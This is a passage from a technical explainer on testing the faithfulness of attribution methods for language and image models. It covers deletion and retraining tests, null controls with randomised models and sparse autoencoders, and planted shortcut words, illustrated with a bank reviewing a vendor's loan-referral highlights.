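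If the model needs both passages to reach 0.90, the same highlight gets 0.70 on each score. Its comprehensiveness looks excellent even though it omits one of the passages the model needs, and only the poor sufficiency reveals the omission. A vendor who reports only one score can therefore hide the kind of error that the other would detect.

Redundancy does more harm when the attribution method itself removes words one at a time. Because leave-one-out scores both passages zero in the either-or case, a later test that deletes the top words will delete the wrong ones. Deleting one passage and recalculating the attribution fixes this. With the missed payments deleted, the flood scores 0.70. Sun illustrates a further limit with a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" in a claim matches the same name in the evidence. Scores for single words can highlight both names but cannot show that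 the match between them mattered. Showing that would require an explanation that scores pairs of words and a test that changes one name and then both.

### Text with holes in it

A more basic flaw of deleting words is that it can leave text such as "We two payments in March". Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the model's training data, so the model's response may be little more than a guess.

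For the baker, the error could go in either direction. The reviewer already suspects that the model refers applicants who write clumsy English. If it does, deleting "missed" may lower the "refer" score because the word is gone, but also raise it because the sentence is now broken. The two effects could cancel, and a faithful highlight would then fail the test.

To measure how large the problem can be, Hooker and colleagues took a standard image classifier with 76.68 per cent accuracy and replaced 90 per cent of each picture's pixels, chosen at random, with a uniform value. Accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New models trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures had therefore survived, and the original model had failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like that. These figures can't be assumed to hold for a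 three-word highlight, because removing 90 per cent of an input is extreme and text differs from images. But they show that a collapse in accuracy after deletion doesn't necessarily mean that important information was removed.

Comparing with random deletion removes part of this error, because random deletions also make the text unnatural. But deleting a verb makes a sentence ungrammatical, while deleting "two" from "We missed two payments in March" does not. A highlight that favoured verbs could therefore beat random words by breaking more grammar, regardless of how the model used the verbs' meaning.

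### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It calculates an attribution for every example in the training and test data, replaces the highest-scored pixels with a uniform value, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data and measures its accuracy. It repeats this with larger shares of the pixels, and with pixels chosen at random. If the attribution gives the highest scores to the pixels that matter, the new model should be less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced.

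On three large image collections, three popular gradient methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random, and often worse. They appeared to work when the researchers skipped the retraining. Two variants, one that averages the squares of noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random, so a method could also pass the test.

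Retraining replaces the model that the reviewer cares about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own demonstration on artificial data shows why it matters. Each example is a list of 16 numbers:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The right answer depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the sixteen numbers depend on $z$, while the noise $\eta$ affects all of them. The researchers deleted the twelve uninformative numbers first, an order they call the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which they count as a false alarm, but with retraining it held up until they began deleting the informative numbers.

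The early fall was partly genuine, however, because a linear model can use the twelve uninformative numbers to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. They are suppressor variables, like the bookkeeping error in a firm's recorded arrears, so deleting them worsens the predictions of a model that uses them. The retrained model learns to predict without them. ROAR therefore measures which inputs hold information that a new model would need. This may be more useful to a scientist studying the data, but the reviewer has to judge a model that already exists.

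Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and dealt with redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful attribution might mark only "great". Masking that word and retraining produces a model that can still predict the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the attribution looks unfaithful. Recursive ROAR recalculates the attribution after each round of masking and retraining, so it masks "liked" next. Accuracy then falls if the attribution method tracks the words each new model uses.

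They sum up the result in one number. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy after masking the top-scored words at step $i$, $b_i$ the accuracy after masking random words, and $b_I$ the accuracy with everything masked. With equal steps, and half weight for the first and last, the score is

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_i (b_i - p_i)}{\sum_i (b_i - b_I)}$$

A score of zero means that the attribution method did no better than random deletion. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the first round of masking removed everything the model could learn from the words. Because the score is defined relative to random deletion, any reported score includes that comparison.

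The scores varied widely across eight datasets and two kinds of model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7 per cent on RoBERTa, a transformer, and −13.9 per cent on an older type of network. On one synthetic reasoning task it scored −27.9 per cent even on RoBERTa, with a wide interval that lay entirely below zero. Plain gradients scored 34.0 per cent on that task, and they need about a fiftieth of the computation. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that users have to measure faithfulness for each task and model. A published result for integrated gradients on some other model is therefore not enough to support a vendor's highlight.

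In Recursive ROAR, the pattern of masks can give away the correct label, because the attributions explain that label. If the software masks "missed" in applications that deserve referral and leaves it visible in the others, a new model can learn that a visible "missed" means "approve". *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises a similar objection for images, where the positions of the missing pixels become a clue. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is but never more so. If they are right, a low score could still come from leakage rather than from an unfaithful method.

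The computing required also limits who can run the test. Hooker and colleagues prepared 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each. Recursive ROAR on text needs less computing because it fine-tunes a small existing model, but the paper introducing it says the method would probably be difficult to use with large language models, and it rules out Shapley values as too slow to compute for every example. A bank that buys its model from a vendor generally can't retrain it at all. If the vendor retrains it, the result describes models of that architecture trained on that task, not the bank's copy specifically.

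### Models trained to read masked text

A model does not need retraining after each deletion if it has already learned to handle missing words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, teach this to RoBERTa, a model trained to guess words hidden behind a mask marker. Training usually hides only 12 to 15 per cent of a text from such models, and they may lose the ability to handle the marker when developers fine-tune them for a task such as sorting loan applications. The paper therefore uses masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch of training examples intact. In the other half, it hides a random share of the words, from none to all, chosen separately for each example.

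Two checks tested whether masked inputs were familiar to the models. In the first, every word was masked, and a model was expected to do at least as well as one that always gives the most common answer. Models with masked fine-tuning did, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. The second check compares the model's internal activity on masked test examples with its activity on masked validation examples, and calculates the probability of a difference at least that large if both came from the same distribution. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. This check can reject the assumption that masked inputs are familiar but cannot prove it.

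The faithfulness test then masks the top-scored tenth of the words, recalculates the attribution, masks another tenth and so on, and compares the fall in performance with that from random masking. On a sentiment task, the same relative score as before came out as follows:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order of masking | 187.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6% |
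| Leave-one-out, sign ignored | 54.9% |
| Gradient, sign ignored | 40.4% |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2% |

A signed method can score above 100 per cent because it separates words that favour the answer from words that count against it. Masking only the words that favour the answer can make the model give the opposite answer, which hurts performance more than masking the whole text. Most methods beat random masking across the 16 datasets, but signed gradient times input did worse than random on this dataset, so the test can fail a method that people use.

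The approach requires little computation at run time and tests the deployed model itself, provided the developer has fine-tuned it to accept masks. That fine-tuning took up to about twice as many passes through the training data. It did not reduce accuracy on intact text, although training of the larger RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on two synthetic tasks. If the bank's vendor fine-tunes the loan model again so that it accepts masks, the result is a new model, and the reviewer's earlier work on the old one may no longer apply. The method also depends on a mask marker, which most models that write text lack. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar leave those models to future work, but suggest telling an instruction-following model that some of the text is redacted.

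Even when a model has been trained on masked text, the drop in its score can be hard to interpret, because the model can guess the hidden words. Given "We [blank] two payments in March" and a later remark about being up to date since, it may infer "missed" and keep its score high. The drop then measures what the word adds to its context, which can be small even when the recommendation depends heavily on the idea of missed payments.

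### Agreement and validity

The same idea reappears as part of a definition in work from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models for interpretability. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, such as masking words, to within a stated tolerance $\xi$:

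$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the scores imply. *Validity* requires that training covered those interventions, so that the model has learned what to do with the altered input.

Agreement requires more than a large drop. If "missed", "two" and "payments" have scores of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, they predict a drop of 0.40, which is close to the observed 0.35. (The definition uses the model's raw output scores, but this example uses probabilities for simplicity.) The attribution must also be accurate for the unshaded words. Under a complete method such as integrated gradients, the scores of all 27 words add up to at most 0.90, so removing three random words should lower the probability by at most 0.10 on average. The observed average was 0.30. No complete attribution can agree with that result to within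 0.10, whichever words it shades. Either adding up word scores describes this model poorly, or the gaps left by the removed words are causing the extra drop.

Which of these readings is right depends on whether the test is valid for the model, and that depends on how the developer trained it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues hold that standard perturbation methods are not valid for an ordinary model, because the blanks and zero vectors they use are unfamiliar to it. By that standard, neither passing nor failing an ordinary deletion test establishes anything about the vendor's highlight.

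Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition because it was trained to restore masked text throughout pretraining. The eight-billion-parameter model's average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because training compute differs, that figure does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

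A company that sells this approach benefits from a definition that other models don't meet. The condition is also stricter than necessary if familiarity is a matter of degree. Language models are trained on many notes, fragments and typing errors. Deleting the baker's whole second sentence leaves "We have run the bakery for six years", an ordinary sentence that the model should handle easily, even if nobody trained it on deletions. Still, the definition requires a vendor to state which edits' effects the highlight is supposed to predict and why the model's response to those edits can be trusted.

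### Changing the edit instead of the model

When retraining is impossible, researchers can try to make the altered text less strange. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting the highlighted words with replacing them with retrieved words, and finds that a highlight's measured faithfulness depends on the choice of method. But the replacement words may carry some of the same meaning. If "missed two payments" becomes "skipped an instalment", the score will barely change and a faithful highlight will look unfaithful.

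*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of small decision models, shows the effect. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a Shapley-based method had a comprehensiveness of 0.664 when the software deleted the cited words and 0.598 when it replaced them with a mask marker. Its sufficiency worsened from 0.260 with deletion to 0.383 with masking. The better methods stayed ahead of the worse ones under both edits, so the choice of edit matters less for ranking methods. But a bank that required a comprehensiveness of at least 0.65, for example, would pass the same highlight under deletion and fail it under masking.

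Words can also be partly removed, by deleting some of a word's representation instead of the whole word. *Noiser* (2025) uses soft versions of both scores, which blank out random parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance. This uses the full range of importance scores instead of just a list of top words. However, more of the text is blanked out when a method gives high scores to many words than when it gives them to few, which can skew comparisons between methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore controls the amount of retained information when it compares methods, the same precaution as matching the number of random words.

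### Deletion methods scored by deletion

In the results above, methods that delete or mask words tend to score best on tests that do the same. LIME led clearly in ERASER. Leave-one-out and the search for the most damaging order led on the models with masked fine-tuning. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected this because those methods benefit from the model's training on masks. The search also optimises the test score itself. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* chooses LIME and a Shapley method partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests.

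An attribution method can legitimately resemble the test used to check it. If a reviewer wants to know what the model would do without certain words, it makes sense to use a method that removes words and observes the output. LIME does this and can still fail a deletion test, because it fits a simple function to random deletions and the test then deletes a particular set of words. In contrast, Sarpong and Commey describe a metric that checks for completeness. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass it automatically, so a pass provides no information about them. Agreement is equally uninformative if the tester only repeats the single-word masking that produced the scores.

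The more serious risk is that the attribution method and the test share a flaw. Suppose the model becomes unsure whenever a sentence loses its verb. Leave-one-out will give verbs high scores, the deletion test will report a large drop, and deleting random words will cause a smaller one, because most of them are not verbs. The highlighted words will pass every check described so far, even though they mainly show the reviewer where deletion breaks the grammar. Replacing a word instead of deleting it would expose this flaw. Changing "missed" to "made" keeps the sentence grammatical, so if the "refer" score stays at 0.90, the large drop after deletion had little to do with missed payments.

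### Results on current language models

There are many recent comparisons on generative models, but most are small. The audit of decision models tested LIME, two Shapley-based methods, leave-one-out and random scores on 100 examples with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. LIME and the Shapley methods had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than leave-one-out and random scores. All three remove words in groups, which may explain why they did better than leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time. By the argument above, removing words in groups also gives them an advantage on a test that does the same.

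On a medical triage task in the same audit, sufficiency was negative for these three methods, meaning the model was more confident when given only the top-scored clinical words than when given the full case description. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* attributes this to filler and distracting sentences that lower the model's confidence. That may be right, but a bare list of clinical words is also an unusual input, and its form could explain the high confidence.

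Other studies give a reviewer less evidence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four faithfulness measures to six models, but uses only seven prompts. *ICE* covers models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, omits integrated gradients for those with 7 billion or more because the method needs too much memory, and has not validated its procedure on models with 70 billion or more. If the vendor's product runs on a much larger model, these results are a reason to try LIME or a Shapley method first, but they don't replace testing the vendor's model.

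The tests also need changes when a model writes text instead of choosing between "approve" and "refer", since there is no single probability to track. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) keeps only the cited source sentences or removes them, has the model write again, and uses a second model to check whether the new text still implies the original statement. The statement should be better preserved when the model sees only the cited sentences than when it sees only the rest of the source. Random sentences failed this test on a set of biographies. When similarity of wording replaced implication as the measure, methods that look for shared words did better, including one based on string matching.

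Removing a source sentence had only a limited effect under every method. The study's explanation is that the model can write plausible text from memory. A model that has memorized a person's birthplace can still state it after the sentence that mentions it is removed. A small effect can therefore mean either that the highlight cited the wrong sentence or that the model could write the text without the source.

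## Tests on models with nothing to explain

In a null control, the reviewer runs the same explanation method on a model that cannot have learned the claimed cause and counts how often the method reports that cause anyway. This differs from a deletion test, which keeps the vendor's model and changes the text. If the software shades "missed payments" just as often for a model never trained on loan applications, the shading is not evidence that the vendor's model learned to use missed payments.

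### The dead salmon

The best-known null control comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Craig Bennett and two colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after the study, attributes the error to the lack of a correction for multiple comparisons.

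When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and a brain scan involves a separate test for each of many small volumes. The baker's text has only 27 words, but if none of them has any effect and the software tests each one at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Testing each word at the resulting level of about 0.19 per cent keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent or less.

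The position paper reproduces the mistake on a language model, BERT, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each review was positive. Without a correction, many were statistically significant. The researchers call this the easy case, because they expect a correction to remove such weak correlations. It is harder to deal with a finding that is far above chance but no stronger than an untrained network would produce.

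### Randomised weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran null controls on saliency maps, the heatmaps that attribution methods draw over images. A network's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned from the training data, so an attribution useful for debugging should change when the weights change. The plain gradient does change for the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where it equals $(w_1, w_2)$.

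The first test replaced trained weights with random ones in three ways: throughout the network, in one layer after another until all the weights were random, and in a single layer while the rest stayed intact. The second trained the same architecture on images with shuffled labels, so the network could not learn any general relationship between images and labels. Both tests compared the resulting attribution maps with those from the original trained network.

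Some maps barely changed, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Leavitt and Morcos note that the maps often resembled the output of an edge detector. Edges also stand out to people, so such a map looks right whatever the network has learned.

Other methods did respond. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomising just the last layer of an image model was enough to bring the rank correlation between the original and new integrated gradients maps close to zero. But passing this test proves little. Software that shaded words at random, seeded by the model's weights, would also pass, because its highlights would be completely different for every set of weights.

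Most of these results are from before 2022 and concern image classifiers. They don't show how often a highlight from a current language model would survive randomisation.

### When an unchanged map is correct

A map that stays the same after randomisation can still be faithful, because the input and the architecture also shape an attribution. Take a linear model with three inputs of very different sizes, and apply gradient times input:

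| Input | Trained weight | Attribution | Random weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −1.2 | −12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.09 |

Both attributions are exactly right, since each product is what that input adds to the output. If the software shades by size and ignores the sign, the two highlights rank the inputs identically and the method fails the test. If it keeps the sign, the rank correlation is −0.5 and the method passes. The choice of similarity measure can therefore decide the result. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with rank correlation, an index of structural similarity between images, and a correlation between histograms of the images' gradients.

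The task also affects the results of these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images containing more than one object, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit, and compared both with a random network. For the trained models, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those for the random network. Both methods therefore passed, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either one.

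Their result suggests why the original test could mislead. In a photograph of a single bird on a plain background, the bird contains both the evidence and most of the edges, so a good map and an edge map highlight the same area. Loan applications could have the same problem if the words about arrears are also the rarest in the text. A random model might react strongly to rare words, and its highlights would then look the same as a trained model's.

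### Matching the null to the claim

A null control is informative only if it removes the thing that the claim is about and leaves everything else in place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build one, including randomising every weight, randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained copy of the model. For the vendor's highlight, the choices might look like this:

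| Claim about the highlight | Null model |
|---|---|
| It reflects something the model learned | Same architecture, all weights random |
| It reflects more than the model's word embeddings | Trained embeddings, random layers above them |
| It reflects how the text relates to referral | Same model fine-tuned on shuffled labels |
| It reflects the vendor's fine-tuning | The model before fine-tuning, with an untrained output layer |

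The first null is the easiest to run and the easiest to beat. A highlight that differs from a random network's may still reflect only general knowledge of English that the model had before the vendor trained it on loan applications. If the vendor claims that the model learned what predicts repayment trouble, the reviewer needs the third null.

### Probes on random language models

The position paper's experiments show how much the choice of null matters. They use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. A probe is not an attribution, so the numbers do not apply to highlights, but people have drawn similar conclusions from both.

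The first experiment trained a probe on each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Every probe on the trained model did much better than random guessing. At no layer was the result statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies, although the gap between the trained and random models widened in the later layers.

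The second experiment used a probe for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The probe did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would conclude that the model had computed something that was already in its input.

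In the third, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters. The null models kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in location. The trained layers raised this slightly, while the random layers reduced it to about 38 per cent by the last layer. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models. So the control does not reject everything. It gave evidence that Pythia's layers had learned something about geography, and that most of what the probe read was already in the embeddings.

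### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A vendor might explain a referral by the model's internal features instead of by words. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction, or feature, and most of the $z_j$ are zero for any given text. To label a feature, a language model writes a description based on the texts that activate the feature most. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. The accuracy of those predictions is the feature's automatic interpretability score.

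In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some with trained weights and some with random ones. In many settings, the average interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. Repeating part of the work with ten times as much training data gave similar results. A noise control scored poorly, which shows that the scoring procedure can return a bad result, but it did not return one for the random transformers.

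A random network can have a feature that responds to a particular word because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. In an untrained Pythia, for example, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about sports shoes, tennis coaches or medical simulators. Heap and colleagues also argue that random weights can preserve sparse structure in the input. If the input is a sparse mixture, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, the same sparse mixture with different directions. They found some evidence for this explanation, and some that the word embeddings are sparse mixtures to begin with, but did not settle which matters more.

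Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In random models, features that responded to many words tended to have poor descriptions. Trained models also had features that responded to many words but still fitted their descriptions, as one would expect of a feature for a concept. Heap and colleagues therefore allow that sparse autoencoders may learn something from trained models, but argue that a high average score does not show this. If the vendor's software reports that a "late payments" feature was active, an accurate label is not enough, because a feature that responds only to the word "late" could have an accurate label even in a model with random weights.

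In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. One version had a frozen decoder, whose directions $d_j$ were random and never changed. Another had a frozen random encoder, so the texts that activated each feature were determined by chance. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

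The random baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier had to recognise a concept from the activity of individual features. For causal editing, which changes one fact in the model's output (such as which country Paris is in) and leaves others alone, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

However, the closest matches often come from the soft-frozen version, which is a weak null. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so almost every useful direction is nearly at right angles to a random one. The soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal about the model.

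The gaps are larger with a fully frozen decoder. Causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. One type of autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variance in the model's activity with a frozen decoder, 79 per cent in the soft-frozen version and 85 per cent when fully trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. Training the directions and the encoder therefore improves results on these measures.

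The exception is recognising concepts, where the frozen decoder matched full training in at least one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues note that this test picks the best feature from tens of thousands, so some will match a concept by chance, which is close to the problem with the salmon. They present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and suggest that any new design should have to clearly beat the frozen versions.

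### Turning a null into a decision rule

Suppose the vendor claims that its model learned to look for arrears. As evidence, the vendor reports that in 70 per cent of 200 applications that mention arrears, at least one of the three highest-scoring words is about arrears. To judge that figure, the reviewer needs to know how often the same software gives this result for models that did not learn to look for arrears.

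The vendor could build 100 null models by fine-tuning on shuffled labels, then run the software on each with the same 200 applications. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, the real model's result must exceed the fifth-highest null result. The finding of 70 per cent would pass if that null result were 46 per cent, but fail if it were 74 per cent.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the equivalent p-value, where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the real model, $B$ is the number of null models and $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$ is the result for null model $b$:

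$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If two of the 100 null models reach 70 per cent, $\hat p$ is 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Adding one to both the count and the number of null models keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, however many null models there are. With $B$ null models, the smallest possible $\hat p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so getting below 5 per cent takes at least 20.

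If a threshold is estimated from 100 null models, its false-positive rate averages 5 per cent over repeated draws, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A given threshold could easily have a true rate of 3 or 8 per cent, so the vendor should apply the threshold to a fresh batch of null models and report how many pass. If 23 of 200 pass, the false-positive rate is about 11.5 per cent, and somebody may have tuned the software on the first batch.

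The 5 per cent rate applies only to models with nothing to find. Unfaithful explanations of the vendor's trained model may pass much more often, so the reviewer can't use 5 per cent as the false-positive rate in Bayes' theorem without a further argument. The rule also doesn't measure power. Software that never shades anything will never give a false positive on a null model, but it will also miss every real cause, and only a test with a planted cause would reveal that failure.

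The rule can also go wrong when the score measures faithfulness directly. For attributions, the position paper suggests using the correlation between the attribution values and the actual effects of interventions, calculated separately for each null model from that model's own attribution. If the null models have random weights, a good method would fail this test. A random network has learned nothing, but its output still depends on its input, and leave-one-out measures that dependence correctly. If the intervention is deleting one word, the correlation is perfect for the vendor's model and for all 100 random ones, so $\hat p = 1$.

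A better comparison scores the null models' attributions against deletions on the vendor's model. This shows whether the vendor's model's own attributions predict its behaviour better than attributions from untrained copies do. The intervention used in the test should still differ from the one used to compute the attributions.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats null models as one part of a larger change. Its authors want researchers to regard an explanation as an estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug, and to report its uncertainty and the alternatives it rules out. They define an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the real one. Let $q$ be a question, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ the real model's answer, $S_e(q)$ the explanation's answer, and $D$ a measure of the difference. The error of the explanation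 is its average over a stated distribution $\mu$ of questions:

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

For the baker, the questions could be "What would the 'refer' score be without these words?", for randomly chosen sets of words. The permitted explanations could be sums of word scores, and $D$ could be the absolute error. If even the best sum has a large error, no highlight of single words describes the model well. If the scores change with each new sample of word sets, a confidence interval would show this.

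More sampling does not help when several explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. The position paper gives a small example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components inside the model, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. In the loan model, $X$ could be whether the text mentions arrears, and $A$ and $B$ could be two separate components that detect this.

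A common way to test an explanation of a model's internals is to switch off every component the explanation leaves out and check whether the model's behavior changes. Suppose two components, $A$ and $B$, are interchangeable, so either one alone is enough to produce the behavior. The explanation that $A$ produces the behavior passes, because switching off $B$ changes nothing. The explanation that $B$ produces it passes for the same reason, and the explanation that both do also passes. Preferring simpler explanations rules out only the last, which is the complete one, and can't decide between the other two.

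A different intervention sets $A$ to 1 when the text mentions no arrears. The output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 instead contradicts the explanation that mentions only $A$, so only the explanation with both components fits both results. Adding interventions can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but never increase it. If the vendor has run only the first test, it should report that either component is sufficient, not pick one.

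The paper also argues that non-identifiability is the common cause of interpretability's false discoveries and unstable results. That is plausible for claims about internal mechanisms but less so for a plain attribution, because each word's exact Shapley value is a single number once the method, the baseline and the model are fixed. The ambiguity arises when the vendor uses that number to support a statement such as "the model referred the baker because of the missed payments", which could be true or false depending on how the model works internally.

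The paper also responds to the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. It argues that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are already statistical remedies, introduced case by case. It exempts studies of what users understand and exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Researchers could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but the paper requires them to state that choice. In the two-component example, the intervention that separates the explanations is obvious because the whole model is visible. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

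## Tests on models with a planted cause

Null controls don't measure power, so the reviewer also needs to know how often the vendor's software finds a cause that is there. The reviewer can't measure this on the vendor's own model, because nobody knows what causes its outputs. A known-answer control uses a different model, in which somebody has planted the cause of the output, so the reviewer can count every miss.

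Suppose the reviewer worries that the model refers applicants because of where they live. The vendor could copy the model and train the copy further on applications in which an invented place name, "Alderford", always goes with "refer". The vendor then adds the name to 100 applications that both models approve without it. If the copy now refers 97 of them and the original still approves nearly all, the name makes the copy refer them. The vendor can then run the highlighting software on the copy and count how often it shades "Alderford". The behavioural check has to come first because, if the extra training had failed to plant the cause, leaving "Alderford" unshaded would be correct but would look like a miss.

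### Shortcut words in text classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of this test for text. It used two models that are now old, BERT and an LSTM, which is a type of network that reads a text in sequence. The researchers took short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and inserted made-up words that occurred nowhere else in the data. In the simplest version, one such word determined the label. In another, the word mattered only if a second inserted word was also present, and in a third, the label depended on which of two words came first. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put one of the words into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither word alone predicted the label.

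They then checked that the models had learned the planted shortcut. On test examples where only the shortcut predicted the label, models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the models trained on altered data were still normal classifiers in other respects.

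The score is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, counting one word for a one-word shortcut and two for a pair. These are the results on short film reviews:

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by size | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
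| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Gradient times input found the single word every time in the LSTM but missed it in most reviews with BERT. The plain gradient was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of each ordered pair in the LSTM. A score of 0.5 on a pair can mean that the method reliably finds one word and ranks the other low, so a reviewer would see only half of the cause.

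Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a vector, which must be reduced to one score. On BERT, using the vector's length gave 0.99 for the single word, while averaging its entries gave about 0.42, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. For integrated gradients on BERT, a padding marker was a slightly better baseline than a mask marker on short reviews (0.79 against 0.71) but far worse on long ones (0.28 against 0.99).

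The plain gradient generally beat LIME on BERT, whereas LIME ranked higher in ERASER's deletion tests. The tasks and gradient variants differed, but a planted-word test, unlike a deletion test, also gives no advantage to methods that work by deletion. Bastings and colleagues recommend the plain gradient for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. They report one training run per setting, so some of the smaller gaps could be noise, but the gap between 1.00 and 0.29 is very unlikely to be.

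### Causes nobody suspects

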